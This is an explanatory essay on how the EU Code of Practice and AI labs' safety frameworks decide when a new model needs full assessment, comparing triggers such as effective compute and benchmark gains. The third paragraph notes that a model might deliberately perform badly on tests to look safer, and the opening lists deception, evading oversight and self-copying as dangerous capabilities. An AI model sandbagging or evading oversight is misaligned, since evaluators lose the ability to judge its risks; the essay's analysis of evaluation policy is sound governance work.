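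Some of the abilities that matter most are hard to test with light-weight benchmarks. The Code's list of 14 potentially dangerous capabilities includes deceiving people, evading human oversight, copying itself and automating AI research. A developer could train a model to be better at one of these without raising its scores on mathematics or general knowledge. The third condition in Appendix 2.2 guards against this, but it applies only to differences the developer knows about or could reasonably foresee.

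A biology test on which both models get full marks would also fail to show the new model's lead. The Code calls for state-of-the-art benchmarks, which should help, but a test can become too easy within months.

Low scores are also an advantage in this comparison, so a company has a reason not to try very hard to get the best performance from its new model. A model that deliberately did badly would also look safer than it was. The Code therefore requires testers to reduce both problems, for example by giving the model suitable tools and enough computing time. The reference model needs the same treatment, because otherwise a difference in testing effort could look like a difference in ability.

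METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a company might put these rules into practice. When a model qualifies for a given risk, the company can use lighter tests, less outside evaluation and simpler reports, but it still watches for unexpected abilities. It has to fully assess any risk for which the model doesn't qualify, so the same model could get lighter treatment for manipulation and a full assessment for cyberattacks.

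### How laboratories compare new models with assessed ones

AI companies' policies have often relied on overall measures of progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 required a comprehensive assessment of a new model if it was "notably more capable" than the last model to have one. A model qualified if it did notably better on automated tests in risky fields, by an amount equivalent to at least a fourfold increase in effective compute (the computing power used in training combined with gains from better methods). It also qualified if six months of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated.

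Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) used similar triggers, aiming to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) relies more on judgement. It covers every new frontier model. It also covers minor updates and smaller models trained from larger ones, but only if their capabilities increase unexpectedly and significantly.

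| Approach | What triggers a fuller assessment | Would a gain in one dangerous skill be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Any relevant score above the reference model's, beyond the allowances | Yes, if a benchmark measures it |
| Anthropic, 2025 | A large gain on risk-related tests, or six months of improvements | Only if the gain is large enough, or after six months |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | A sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning | Not by itself |
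| OpenAI, 2025, for minor updates | An unexpected and significant gain | Yes, if OpenAI judges it significant |

Effective compute is a single number, so it can miss a large improvement in one skill from a small amount of specialised training. A time limit is a crude but sensible precaution because it doesn't depend on anyone having chosen the right tests. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) centres on risk reports and includes rules for their outside review.

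Anthropic still uses overall comparisons when it describes new models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says the model is "not more capable overall" than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. Opus 5 could still be better at some dangerous skill, so the statement is weaker than the EU condition. But Anthropic also tested Opus 5 and reported no new concerning alignment properties.

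Developers can't use this shortcut when a new model is clearly stronger. Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5 as the most capable model it had trained, so it couldn't argue that an older model already covered the new one's abilities.

Dominance can still show in such cases that a new model needs at least the same precautions as an old one. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the later models, says that Mythos 5.1 is not "strictly better" than Mythos 5 in general, but that for dangerous capabilities it is fair to assume Mythos 5.1 is "strictly more capable". If so, Mythos 5.1 has passed every danger threshold that Mythos 5 passed. It may also have passed others, so it still needs its own tests.

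Even a perfect comparison of skills can't show that two products are equally safe, because safety also depends on safeguards. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 is available to the general public, and its safeguards block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. A less capable model without those safeguards could help an attacker more than Fable 5.1 does, even if Fable 5.1's underlying model dominates it on every skill.
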